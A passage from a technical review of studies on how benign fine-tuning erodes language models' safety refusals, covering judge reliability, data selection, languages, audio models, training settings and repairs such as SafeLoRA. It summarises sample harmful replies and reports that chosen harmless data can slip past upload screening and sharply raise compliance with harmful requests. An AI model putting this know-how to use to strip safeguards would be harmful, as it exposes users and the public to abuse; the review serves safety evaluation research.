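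For Mistral, fine-tuning raised the average toxicity, the maximum and the spread. The average stayed around 0.3, but some replies scored far higher. Llama complied with more requests as training went on, yet the average toxicity of its replies barely moved from where it started. These are some of the replies after five epochs:

| Request | Model | Reply | SORRY-Bench judge | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
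| Insults for a mother-in-law | Llama | A gloomy remark about the economy | Complied | 0.04 |
| Insults for a mother-in-law | Mistral | A list of crude insults | Complied | 0.90 |
| An anonymous death threat | Llama | A vague threat from "the raven" | Complied | 0.57 |
| An anonymous death threat | Mistral | A long, explicit threat | Complied | 0.91 |
| Abuse of Asian students | Llama | A scolding for the user | Refused | 0.55 |
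| Abuse of Asian students | Llama | Xenophobic abuse | Complied | 0.65 |

The replies in the first two rows count equally towards a compliance rate, though only one of them could hurt anybody. The scolding received almost as high a toxicity score as the first death threat, presumably because it repeats the user's hostile words. Toxicity scores also measure only offensive language, so they don't capture the harm in instructions for fraud or malware.

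The same test on GPT-4o-mini gave the most worrying result. After fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, the model complied with fewer of the benchmark's requests than before, so a provider that tracked only refusals would have recorded an improvement. But some of the replies it did give were more toxic than any from the released version, including a threat to kill someone for voting.

### A different list of prompts

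Even with the same judge, the choice of prompts can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored Llama-8B after fine-tuning on GSM8k, separately on each of their four prompt sets. The general trend over the epochs looked similar across the sets, but the final harmfulness rate was well below the released model's on SORRY-Bench and above it on BeaverTails-Intent.

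A rate pooled over several prompt sets hides differences between them, because it is an average weighted by the number of prompts each set happens to contain. If fine-tuning lowered the rate by 3 points on SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts and raised it by 3 points on BeaverTails-Intent's 500, the pooled change would be +0.2 points. If the two set sizes were swapped, it would be −0.2 points.

The two sets also differ in content. SORRY-Bench has a whole domain of medical, financial and legal advice that a chatbot may be unqualified to give, while BeaverTails-Intent is meant to hold only requests with clear ill intent. GPT-4o's sorting was rough, matching the team's judgment on 78 of the 100 labels they checked by hand. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields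 such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. If so, the rise on BeaverTails-Intent deserves somewhat more trust than the fall on SORRY-Bench, though nobody has tested this on these models.

### How often the judges are wrong

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared the safety judge Llama Guard 3 with two human raters, who labelled replies without knowing which model or condition had produced them. The judge matched the raters' consensus on 94.8% of 97 replies. In all five errors, it flagged a reply that both raters considered safe.

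*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study gave 100 HarmBench prompts to four open models, sometimes plainly and sometimes through one of four jailbreak methods, and collected human labels for 6,642 replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judges, including Llama Guard 3, were right only a little more than half the time.

Most of the conflict comes from how the replies were chosen. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. That removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and left the doubtful cases. The human labellers rated 1,437 of the 6,642 replies as harmful, about 22%. Some of the jailbreak methods also choose their output by a judge's score, and one makes up to 10,000 attempts per prompt, so the chosen replies are likely to include many that the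 judge scored wrongly.

Studies of benign fine-tuning mostly ask plain questions and score every reply, so their error rates should be closer to the first study's. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy depended on which model had written the replies. On flagged replies to plain questions, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so a judge validated on the released model may do worse on the fine-tuned version.

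Agreement among judges is low too. Researchers often express it as kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. SORRY-Bench's judge reached 0.81 against human labels when its makers tested it, but in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven safety judges together had a kappa of about 0.23 on one large set of replies. StrongREJECT, which checks for compliance, had a kappa of about 0.1 with two versions of Llama Guard, which check for listed hazards, while two language models prompted to act as judges reached 0.67 with each other. Much of the apparent error therefore comes from the difference between refusal and harmlessness.

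### When a judge can create a change

Whether these errors matter depends on whether they stay constant. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful replies, $t$ the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

$$r = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same before and after fine-tuning, the change in the measured rate is

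$$\Delta r = (t - f)\,\Delta p$$

A judge with steady errors multiplies every real change by $t - f$, which is at most 1. With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, a true rise from 5% to 25% is measured as 18 points instead of 20. The same judge would slightly understate the spread between seeds, but it can't produce a rise where none exists.

To do that, fine-tuning has to change $t$ or $f$, as it did with ARC, where harmless one-letter replies raised $f$. At the extreme, Qwen-4B might have given no harmful replies after ARC, in which case the whole 48.7% would be false alarms.

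The formula also implies that $f$, the share of harmless replies a judge wrongly flags, can't be larger than the measured rate $r$, as long as the judge flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones. Llama Guard flagged 5.1% of the released Llama-8B's replies, so it wrongly flagged at most about one in twenty of that model's harmless replies.

### Judging a repair

Errors of this size matter most when testing whether a repair works, because repairs usually shift the rate by only a few points. SafeLoRA, one of the two methods whose results nobody could compare, uses the difference between a model's weights before and after its developer's safety training to define the "safety" part of weight space. After a customer's LoRA run, it compares the update with its projection onto that part. Where the two differ too much, it keeps only the projection. It needs no extra data or training, but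 it needs the model's weights from both before and after safety training.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied it to their own runs. The table compares the most accurate LoRA checkpoint with the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint on the two tasks with long answers.

| Task and model | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmfulness | SafeLoRA: accuracy | SafeLoRA: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, Llama-1B | 35.8% | 11.2% | 32.7% | 7.2% |
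| GSM8k, Llama-8B | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| GSM8k, Qwen-4B | 72.8% | 8.5% | 79.1% | 6.9% |
| GSM8k, Qwen-8B | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
| Science10k, Llama-1B | 55.4% | 10.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% |
| Science10k, Llama-8B | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Science10k, Qwen-4B | 75.3% | 14.2% | 76.8% | 8.3% |
| Science10k, Qwen-8B | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

On maths, SafeLoRA lowered the harmfulness rate of all four models and made both Qwen models more accurate. On science, the two larger models, with 8 billion parameters each, were less accurate and more harmful with SafeLoRA. A study's conclusion about the method could therefore depend on which tasks and models it tested.

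Vishnubhotla and colleagues write that SafeLoRA makes both Llama models safer but somewhat less accurate. For Llama-8B on science, that holds only for the SafeLoRA checkpoint they selected for its low harmfulness, which scored 3.3% against plain LoRA's 3.6%. Selecting the lowest of many scores makes a method look safer than it is, and they did not select the LoRA checkpoints this way. On ARC, Qwen-4B's score fell from 48.7% to 5.8% with SafeLoRA, but this may only be because SafeLoRA's projection stopped the model from answering in single letters, as it tended to do with the Llama models.

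The choice of judge can also change whether a repair appears to improve or reduce safety. Han and Takahashi tested a small weight update that pushes public fine-tuned models back towards refusal, and used three general-purpose language models to judge the replies. All three judges gave the same label to only 22.4% of 275,966 rows. On the models with one to two billion weights, using a single judge could turn the measured safety gain into a loss for the same replies. Han and Takahashi used the majority label, but it still marked some replies that began with an apology and a refusal as successful attacks, and some how-to guides as refusals.

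### Is the whole effect an artefact?

A sceptic could argue that benign fine-tuning doesn't weaken refusal and that judges merely misread models whose style has changed. This is plausible for some results. Neither the jumps on ARC nor the apparent gain on BoolQ is evidence of lost safety. Changes of 2 or 3 points on a single benchmark with a single judge, such as Llama-8B's move from 5.1% to 7.8% after BoolQ, could be real or could come from judging errors, as could most rankings of repair methods.

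Judge error is unlikely to explain the large rises on free-text data. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of replies that GPT-4o mini judged harmful rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, averaged over two seeds. With 100 Dolly examples it reached 66.9%. If the Alpaca-trained model was no more harmful than before, the formula implies that the judge wrongly flagged about 74% of its harmless replies, up from at most 6% before fine-tuning. Llama Guard's false-alarm rate was at most 48.7% even on one-letter replies, and these models were trained on ordinary prose.

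A second judge also helps answer the objection. In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Phi-3-medium and Qwen3-4B on Alpaca and had GPT-4o score the replies to two harmful benchmarks, then repeated the scoring with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four rates ranged from 32.1% to 76.0% under GPT-4o, and Gemini's differed from them by at most 1.6 points. The comparison leaves out the released models, so it covers only the level after training. Two strong judges can also make the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously but people disagreed with them. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between its judges, so it reports every result under several of them.

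Capability scores give a further check, because a model that has lost general competence is more likely to produce odd text that judges misread. After 100 Alpaca examples, Guo's Llama scored 55.0% on MMLU, a broad four-option test of knowledge, down from 68.6%. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its harmfulness rate of 71.2% is hard to interpret. The LoRA version trained on the same 5,000 examples gives the clearest evidence of safety loss, because it still scored 65.3% on MMLU while its harmfulness rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%.

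## Fine-tunes on different harmless data

Some harmless fine-tunes weaken refusal by far more than judge error can explain, and the size of the loss depends partly on the customer's training data. Training on each of several random samples measures how much the loss would vary among customers with similar data. Most experiments don't imitate customers in this way. Many researchers instead pick the examples most likely to do damage and compare them with a random sample. That comparison shows how bad the loss can get, but an ordinary customer would rarely see one that large.

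### A hundred examples from one dataset

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched harmless datasets for the examples that most damage a model's safety. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by how closely Llama-2-7b-Chat's internal response to each one matched its internal response to known harmful examples. They then fine-tuned the model for five epochs (25 updates) on the top 100 examples, and separately on 100 random ones. They tested the fine-tuned models on AdvBench, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, and counted only answers with the top score of 5 as harmful. The table gives the average harmfulness rate over five seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

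| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 0% | 0% |
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| 100 top-ranked examples | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| 100 lowest-ranked examples | 3.8% (1.3) | 17.5% (12.0) |
| Whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

The top-ranked harmless examples from Alpaca did as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which gave 65.8%. Lists, bullet points and maths problems were common among the top-ranked examples. Random samples of maths data also did more damage than random samples of general instructions.

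The result depended on how the ranking was done, though. With a simpler version, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples produced a rate of 53.1% and the top-ranked ones only 46.6%, so resemblance to harmful data doesn't predict the safety loss by itself.

A customer is unlikely to pick the worst hundred examples by chance. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples once the safety-related ones are removed, so a random hundred contains on average 100 × 100 / 50,000 = 0.2 of the worst hundred, and about 82% of random hundreds contain none of them. The 66.5% is therefore a worst case, and the 13.0% for random examples is the estimate of an ordinary customer's result.

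The standard deviation is 8.6 points, so one customer might end up near 4% and another near 22%. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 5 to 25 points. The last row of the table suggests that this spread is not due to which examples were drawn. The five whole-dataset runs for each dataset used the same examples and differed only in seed, yet the standard deviation was still 9.2 points for Alpaca and 8.2 for Dolly.

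That is several times the 1 to 3 points that the seed probably contributed in the experiment by Fraser and colleagues. The table therefore doesn't show that drawing a different random hundred adds much to the variation the seed already causes. The comparison is loose, because the whole-dataset runs used larger batches and many more updates. The table gives only the total variation, so isolating the effect of the sample would require drawing several samples and training on each one with several seeds.

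Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked instead for outliers, which are examples with an unusually strong effect on the model's weights. They also started from Llama-2-7b-Chat, but used the 330-prompt benchmark that Qi's team built and reported GPT-4's average harmfulness score, from 1 to 5, rather than a harmfulness rate. The released model scored 1.18. It scored 1.13 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 3.47 after training on 100 outliers, close to the 3.55 it scored after 100 openly harmful examples. With Dolly, the scores were 1.21 for random examples and 3.71 for outliers.

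In this experiment, an ordinary customer fine-tuning on 100 examples would have seen almost no loss of safety, and the random samples' scores varied by only about 0.1 between runs. The outliers, however, weakened the safety of seven models.

Guan and colleagues also found that more than 90% of the outliers in their first selection had very short answers. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens sharply reduced refusals, but the model then replied to almost everything in a word or two. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, it answered only "Cocaine." A judge can fairly call that compliance, although it gives the user little to act on. The models that Vishnubhotla's team trained on single-letter quiz answers also began giving very short replies.

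### Damage from ordinary samples

Training on a random hundred examples did little harm to Llama-2-7b-Chat in both experiments. Guo and colleagues got a very different result with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples, using the same number of epochs, batch size and learning rate as He and colleagues. For comparison, they picked the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, first by He and colleagues' ranking and then by Guan and colleagues' ranking. If a few bad examples cause the loss of refusals, a sample without them should leave the model safe.

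They repeated the test on two versions of the model that they had given extra refusal training, one on 256 safety examples and one on about 10,000. GPT-4o mini judged the answers to the benchmark from Qi's team.

| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | 100 random examples | Least conflict, He's ranking | Least conflict, Guan's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
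| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

For the standard model, fine-tuning on a random sample raised the harmfulness rate by 70 points, while the sample selected to do the least damage raised it by 46.5, about a third less. Selecting with Guan's ranking reduced the increase by only about a seventh. On the model with the most refusal training, the sample selected with that ranking did more damage than the random one.

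These are averages over two seeds, so gaps of a few points mean little. Guo and colleagues report the random-sample recipe in two places, and the averages differ by 0.8, 2.7 and 3.8 points for the three starting models. The 23.5-point gap between the random sample and the least damaging one is much larger. In their introduction, they call the damage from the two kinds of sample comparable, which is too strong. In their results section, they say more carefully that conflict with safety affects how severe the loss is, but that refusal breaks down even without that conflict. The figures support this.

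Fine-tuning on a random hundred examples led to a rate of 13.0% in 2024 and 76.2% in 2026, a gap that is harder to explain. The main training settings matched, so the most likely causes are differences in the released model and in the prompts and judge used to test it. The training method also matters. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the same hundred examples, the rate was 2.4%, below the released model's.

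Wang and colleagues, who also trained with LoRA, saw equally little damage from ordinary data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. On AdvBench, the average judge scores afterwards were 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help. A set of 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples from the earlier research did modest damage, with scores of 1.20, 1.59 and 1.04, whereas He and colleagues had measured 3.8 with such examples on Llama-2-7b-Chat. Harmless data that Wang's team built to weaken refusal raised the scores to between 2.08 and 2.82. Llama Guard flagged none of these training examples, so a provider that screens customers' uploads for harmful content would have let them through.

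The choice of examples therefore explains much of how severe the safety loss is, and why one small dataset can do far more damage than another of the same size. It doesn't explain why some models lose much of their safety after training on a random sample. Screening out the most suspicious examples before training Llama-3.1-8B this way would still have produced a model that answered most harmful requests.

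### When the whole dataset is unusual

A tutoring company may have only maths problems, and a recipe site only lists, so a customer's entire dataset could have the features that He and colleagues found in the most damaging examples. For such a customer, the results for chosen examples may be a better guide to the safety loss than the results for random examples from Alpaca.

To test whether the content of the data matters, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to them, with five seeds for each dataset. The harmfulness rates were much lower than after training on the original answers. One epoch on its own Dolly answers made the model safer than it was at the start, though more epochs made it slightly less safe than at the start. Both kinds of training used LoRA, the same settings and the same rounding of the weights to save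 memory, so none of these can be the main cause of the safety loss.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this result. Training on an answer $a$ to a question $u$ moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that makes $a$ more probable, which is the gradient of $\log p_\theta(a \mid u)$. Averaged over the answers that the model itself would write, this gradient is zero:

$$\sum_a p_\theta(a \mid u)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid u) \;=\; \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(a \mid u) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid u) \;=\; \nabla_\theta\, 1 \;=\; 0$$

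Training on an answer makes it more likely and others less likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. When the answers are sampled from the model itself, these pushes cancel out on average. Answers from another source don't cancel out this way, so they pull the model towards a style or content it would not have produced. The cancellation is exact only for answers sampled at temperature 1 and only before the first update. Even then, a finite set of answers leaves a random push, which may be why a little safety was lost in the later epochs.

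Fine-tuning on answers drafted by the released model may therefore weaken refusal less than fine-tuning on answers from elsewhere. The evidence comes from one small model, which may not have refused much to begin with. It compares two kinds of data that the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how customers' results vary.

### Which kind of data does more damage

The results don't agree on how to rank ordinary datasets by risk. Researchers have compared Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction datasets, more often than any other pair. In Guo's experiment, 100 Alpaca examples did more damage than 100 Dolly examples to Llama-3.1-8B but less to Qwen2.5-7B (63.6% for Alpaca against 73.6% for Dolly). In the experiment by He and colleagues, Alpaca did more damage with 100 random examples, but Dolly did more with the whole dataset.

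Such comparisons are also hard to make fair. Fraser and colleagues used the same number of examples from each dataset, but Dolly's contain more text. Training GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service cost them $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca. A model trained on more text may change more, whatever the text is about.

Comparisons between tasks conflict too. In *Multitask-Bench*, Jan, Aldahoul and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for summarization, code generation, translation and classification, and found that code generation and translation weakened safety most. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found nearly the reverse for code, as their task sequences that ended with code did the least harm. In experiments by He and colleagues, random maths data did more damage than general instructions, but Llama-8B's harmfulness rate rose by less than 2 points when Vishnubhotla's team trained it on school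 maths with LoRA.

Each of these rankings may be right for its own model, training method and test. Jan and colleagues also found that models, with or without fine-tuning, had weaker safeguards for translation and classification, and answered 73% to 92% of harmful prompts in some categories. A customer who builds a translation tool and tests it only with direct questions could miss this weakness.

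In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on Alpaca and on smaller, narrower datasets of legal, cybersecurity and electrical engineering questions. To make the amount of training comparable, they stopped every run at the same level of error on the training data. They then attacked each model with three automated methods that alter a harmful prompt to get past a refusal, and averaged the harmfulness rates.

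| Training data | Harmfulness rate | Change from released model |
|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 18.8% | – |
| Engineering | 20.0% | +1.2 points |
| Alpaca | 20.4% | +1.6 points |
| Legal | 21.7% | +2.9 points |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | +2.9 points |

Pandey and colleagues single out the legal and cybersecurity models as more vulnerable, but the differences are tiny. Apart from rounding, the success rate for each attack is a multiple of 1.25%, which implies 80 prompts per attack. If so, the three attacks succeeded in 45 of 240 attempts on the released model, 49 on the Alpaca model and 52 on the legal model. The difference of seven between the released and legal models could easily come from the seed or from chance in the attacks. The experiment is better evidence that a short LoRA run on a narrow dataset does little damage than that one field is riskier than another.

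The same team also found that longer answers, more toxic text and a less varied vocabulary correlated with higher harmfulness rates. But the correlations include two openly harmful datasets, which gave by far the highest rates, at 42.5% and 61.7%. The reported significance levels are consistent with 18 data points, which would be six datasets counted once for each attack. Six datasets are too few to tell which feature caused the damage, especially since Guan and colleagues found that very short answers are the dangerous ones.

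### The same examples in nine languages

Translating a dataset allows a more controlled test, because the language changes while the content stays nearly the same. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, generated 1,000 harmless English examples in the style of Dolly and used a language model to translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six chat models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on each version, using LoRA and three seeds. Then they tested every model on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers had corrected the translated test prompts.

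The table shows the three-seed averages on the English test for the smallest model from each family, after one epoch.

| Model | Before | English data | Portuguese data | Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The choice of language changed the English rate by about 11 points for Gemma, 12 for Llama and 36 for Qwen. After fine-tuning, Qwen also complied with fewer harmless requests, so its large drop is not an improvement. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model's general quality had collapsed.

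The biggest rise was in a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, and an English test would not have shown it. The model barely changed on the English prompts after training on English data, and it usually became safer on them after training on other languages. But the version trained on Portuguese answered four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as the released model did. Such ratios are large partly because the released models usually comply less often in other languages than in English. Gemma 3 1B, for example, went from 17.7% to 60.3% compliance on the Portuguese test.

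For the two smallest Llama and Gemma models, fine-tuning on languages with more text online tended to produce higher harmfulness rates on the test in the same language, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.70. The link was weaker for the larger models, and it wasn't statistically significant on the English test for any of the six models. Poor translation explains some of the odd results. Native speakers rated 17% of the sampled Irish examples as inaccurate, compared with 2% or less for every other language, and Irish was the only language that didn't sharply raise Gemma 3 1B's harmfulness rate.

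These comparisons are between languages that the researchers chose. Averaging over three seeds makes the results steadier, but it doesn't show how much two customers with Portuguese data would differ. The order of the languages can also change with the training setup. In the original Gemma 3 1B runs, Portuguese data did more damage than English data on the English test, but it did less (36.8% against 44.1%) when Hawkins and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker LoRA setting.

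### Spoken data

Audio models use an encoder to convert speech into numbers, and a language model generates a written answer from them. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three such models with LoRA on recordings of people asking factual questions in 11 English accents. They trained only the language model. To test the models, they converted AdvBench's 520 instructions into speech and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the written answers.

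This experiment includes random samples of three sizes as well as chosen ones. The chosen samples consist of the harmless recordings most similar to harmful ones. The team tried four measures of similarity, and the last column gives the highest rate among them.

| Model | Released | Random quarter | Random half | Random three quarters | Worst chosen quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% | 87.1% |
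| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 30.1% |

Like the result for the top-ranked Alpaca examples, the 87.1% is a worst case. The most damaging quarter for Kimi-Audio was picked by similarity in the meaning of the words, while for the other two models it was picked by a measure that combines the words with the sound of the voice. For Qwen2.5-Omni, a quarter chosen only by how the voices sounded also did more damage than one chosen only by what they said. The 87.1% also depended on details a customer would hardly think about. When Roh and colleagues mixed café noise into the same training recordings, Kimi-Audio's rate fell to 1.0%, and with traffic noise it was 18.5%.

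The format of the data also mattered, and its effect differed between models. The team trained two of the models on a selected quarter of the questions, using either recordings or written transcripts of the same questions and answers. Audio Flamingo 3 had a harmfulness rate of 20.2% after training on the recordings and 2.1% after the transcripts, while Qwen2.5-Omni had 9.4% after the recordings and 16.4% after the transcripts.

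Fine-tuning on random samples is the closest match to what an ordinary customer would do, and it raised the rate of harmful answers every time for two of the three models. Results for the third, Kimi-Audio, were erratic. The released model gave 24 harmful answers out of 520. After fine-tuning on a random half of the recordings it gave 15, and after fine-tuning on a random three quarters it gave 170. Each figure is a single result with no measure of spread, so the jump could come from the extra data, the particular recordings or the seed.

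## Fine-tunes with different training settings

Two customers who train the same released model on the same examples can still get very different harmfulness rates if they choose different training settings. Most of these settings affect how far training moves the weights. In most of these experiments the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is AdamW. It rescales each gradient, so one update moves a trainable weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at most. With $N$ examples, $E$ epochs and a batch size of $B$, the number of updates $T$ and the furthest a weight is likely to move are

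$$T = \frac{E\,N}{B}, \qquad |\Delta\theta_i| \lesssim \eta\,T$$

A weight moves about $\eta T$ only if every update pushes it the same way. If the pushes were random, it would typically move about $\eta\sqrt{T}$.

| Setting | Effect on the weight update |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Makes every step longer or shorter in proportion |
| Number of examples, epochs | More of either means more steps |
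| Batch size | A larger batch means fewer steps, each with less noise |
| Optimizer | Changes the length or direction of each step |
| LoRA in place of full fine-tuning | Limits the change to the product of two thin matrices |
| LoRA rank and layers | Higher rank or more layers allow a larger change |
| Prompt template | Hardly affects the size, but changes which inputs the update fits |

### Learning rate and batch size

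Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch at two learning rates and four batch sizes. They measured harmfulness rates on their 330 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Batch size | Updates (about) | Learning rate 0.00002 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 32 | 1,560 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 16 | 3,130 | 23.6% | 46.4% |

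Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 gave eight times as many updates but raised the harmfulness rate by less than half. The learning rate therefore matters more than $\eta T$ would suggest, and $\eta\sqrt{T}$ fits the table better, as if many of the small updates cancel out. Each cell is a single run, and He and colleagues found a standard deviation of 9.2 points across seeds after one epoch on Alpaca. The gaps between neighbouring batch sizes therefore mean little, but the doubling is more reliable because it appears in all four rows.

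*DataRx* (2026) reports that the higher learning rate generally gave better accuracy on the customer's task, so a customer who picks settings by accuracy will tend to choose the ones that damage safety more. Mistral, the model with the weakest safety to begin with, lost a lot of it even at the lower rate of 0.00002.

Batch size sometimes depends on the customer's hardware. Vishnubhotla and colleagues aimed for a batch of 16 but sometimes cut it to 8 or 4 to fit their graphics chip's memory. Gradient accumulation gets around the memory limit by adding up the gradients of several small batches before each update. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) found that more accumulation lowered the harmfulness rates of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B while the quality of their answers held up.

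### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the number of examples

Guo and colleagues compared training methods at two data sizes, training on Alpaca examples for five epochs. The table gives harmfulness rates on the benchmark from Qi's team, as judged by GPT-4o mini and averaged over two seeds. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 6.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
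|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Full fine-tuning with ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 32.7% | 60.3% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

With full fine-tuning, 25 updates on 100 examples caused all of the safety loss, and training on 5,000 examples added none. LoRA caused no loss on either model at 100 examples. At 5,000, it removed much of Llama's refusal, while Qwen stayed near 9%. A customer who tests a small LoRA fine-tune and then scales up the data could therefore miss most of the safety loss.

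Extra refusal training before release did not reliably help. Guo and colleagues first trained versions of Llama and Qwen on 256 more safety examples, then fine-tuned them with LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Llama reached 58.8% and Qwen 21.2%, both worse than the standard models. With about 10,000 safety examples, Llama reached 31.2%, which was better than the standard version, but Qwen reached 16.7%, which was still worse.

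For each batch, adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM) shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the error, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. ASAM halved the damage to Qwen at 100 examples but made little difference to either model at 5,000. Kim and colleagues tested a simpler change, gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length. Clipping during training on Dolly lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 9.6%.

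Guo's LoRA and full runs also differed in learning rate (0.0002 for LoRA, 0.00005 for full) and batch size (32 and 20). LoRA's higher learning rate doesn't mean that it moved the model further. Its change to a weight matrix is $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ a scaling number. Guo and colleagues used $r = 32$ and $\alpha = 64$. $B$ starts at zero, so after $t$ updates its entries are at most about $\eta t$. If the entries of $A$ start at around 0.01, which is typical for a model of this width, one entry of the change is a sum of 32 products with random signs:

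$$|\Delta W_{ij}| \approx \frac{64}{32}\times\sqrt{32}\times 0.01\times \eta t \approx 0.11\,\eta t$$

With 100 examples, that comes to about 0.0005 after LoRA's roughly 20 updates, compared with a limit of 0.00125 for the 25 updates of full fine-tuning. LoRA probably moved individual weights less than half as far as full fine-tuning did, and in many fewer directions. The estimate holds only early in training, while $B$ is small and $A$ is close to its starting values.

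Qi and colleagues got the opposite result in 2023. After one epoch on Alpaca, Llama-2-7b-Chat had a harmfulness rate of 25.2% with LoRA and 16.1% with full fine-tuning. They used the recommended settings for each method, with a batch size of 16 for LoRA and 128 for full fine-tuning. At a batch size of 16, full fine-tuning gave 23.6%, so most of LoRA's apparent disadvantage probably came from the extra updates that a smaller batch size produces.

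There is less evidence on rank and layers. By the same estimate, raising the rank from 16 to 64 while keeping $\alpha$ equal to the rank doubles the typical early change to a weight. Vishnubhotla and colleagues varied the rank and the layers, but they plot the average and spread across all four combinations together. In the multilingual experiments by Hawkins and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B's rate after training on English data was about a third lower with the weaker LoRA setting.

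### The disagreement over epochs

Researchers disagree on whether more epochs make a model less safe. For *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Fraser and colleagues describe their result as a general rise in harmfulness with more epochs. The other results differ in method, learning rate and judge.

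| Experiment | Method and learning rate | What the judge looks for | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-Chat | Full, 0.00002 | Harmful content | 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0% after 1, 3 and 5 epochs |
| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI's service | Harmful content | 31.8%, 27.3% and 23.0% after 1, 3 and 5 epochs |
| Fraser and colleagues | LoRA, 0.00002 | Compliance | Rise or no change |
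| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | LoRA, 0.0002 | Harmful content | Rise in the first epoch or two, then a fall |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Full, 0.00002 | Missing refusal phrases | Fall from 15.6% to 8.6% |
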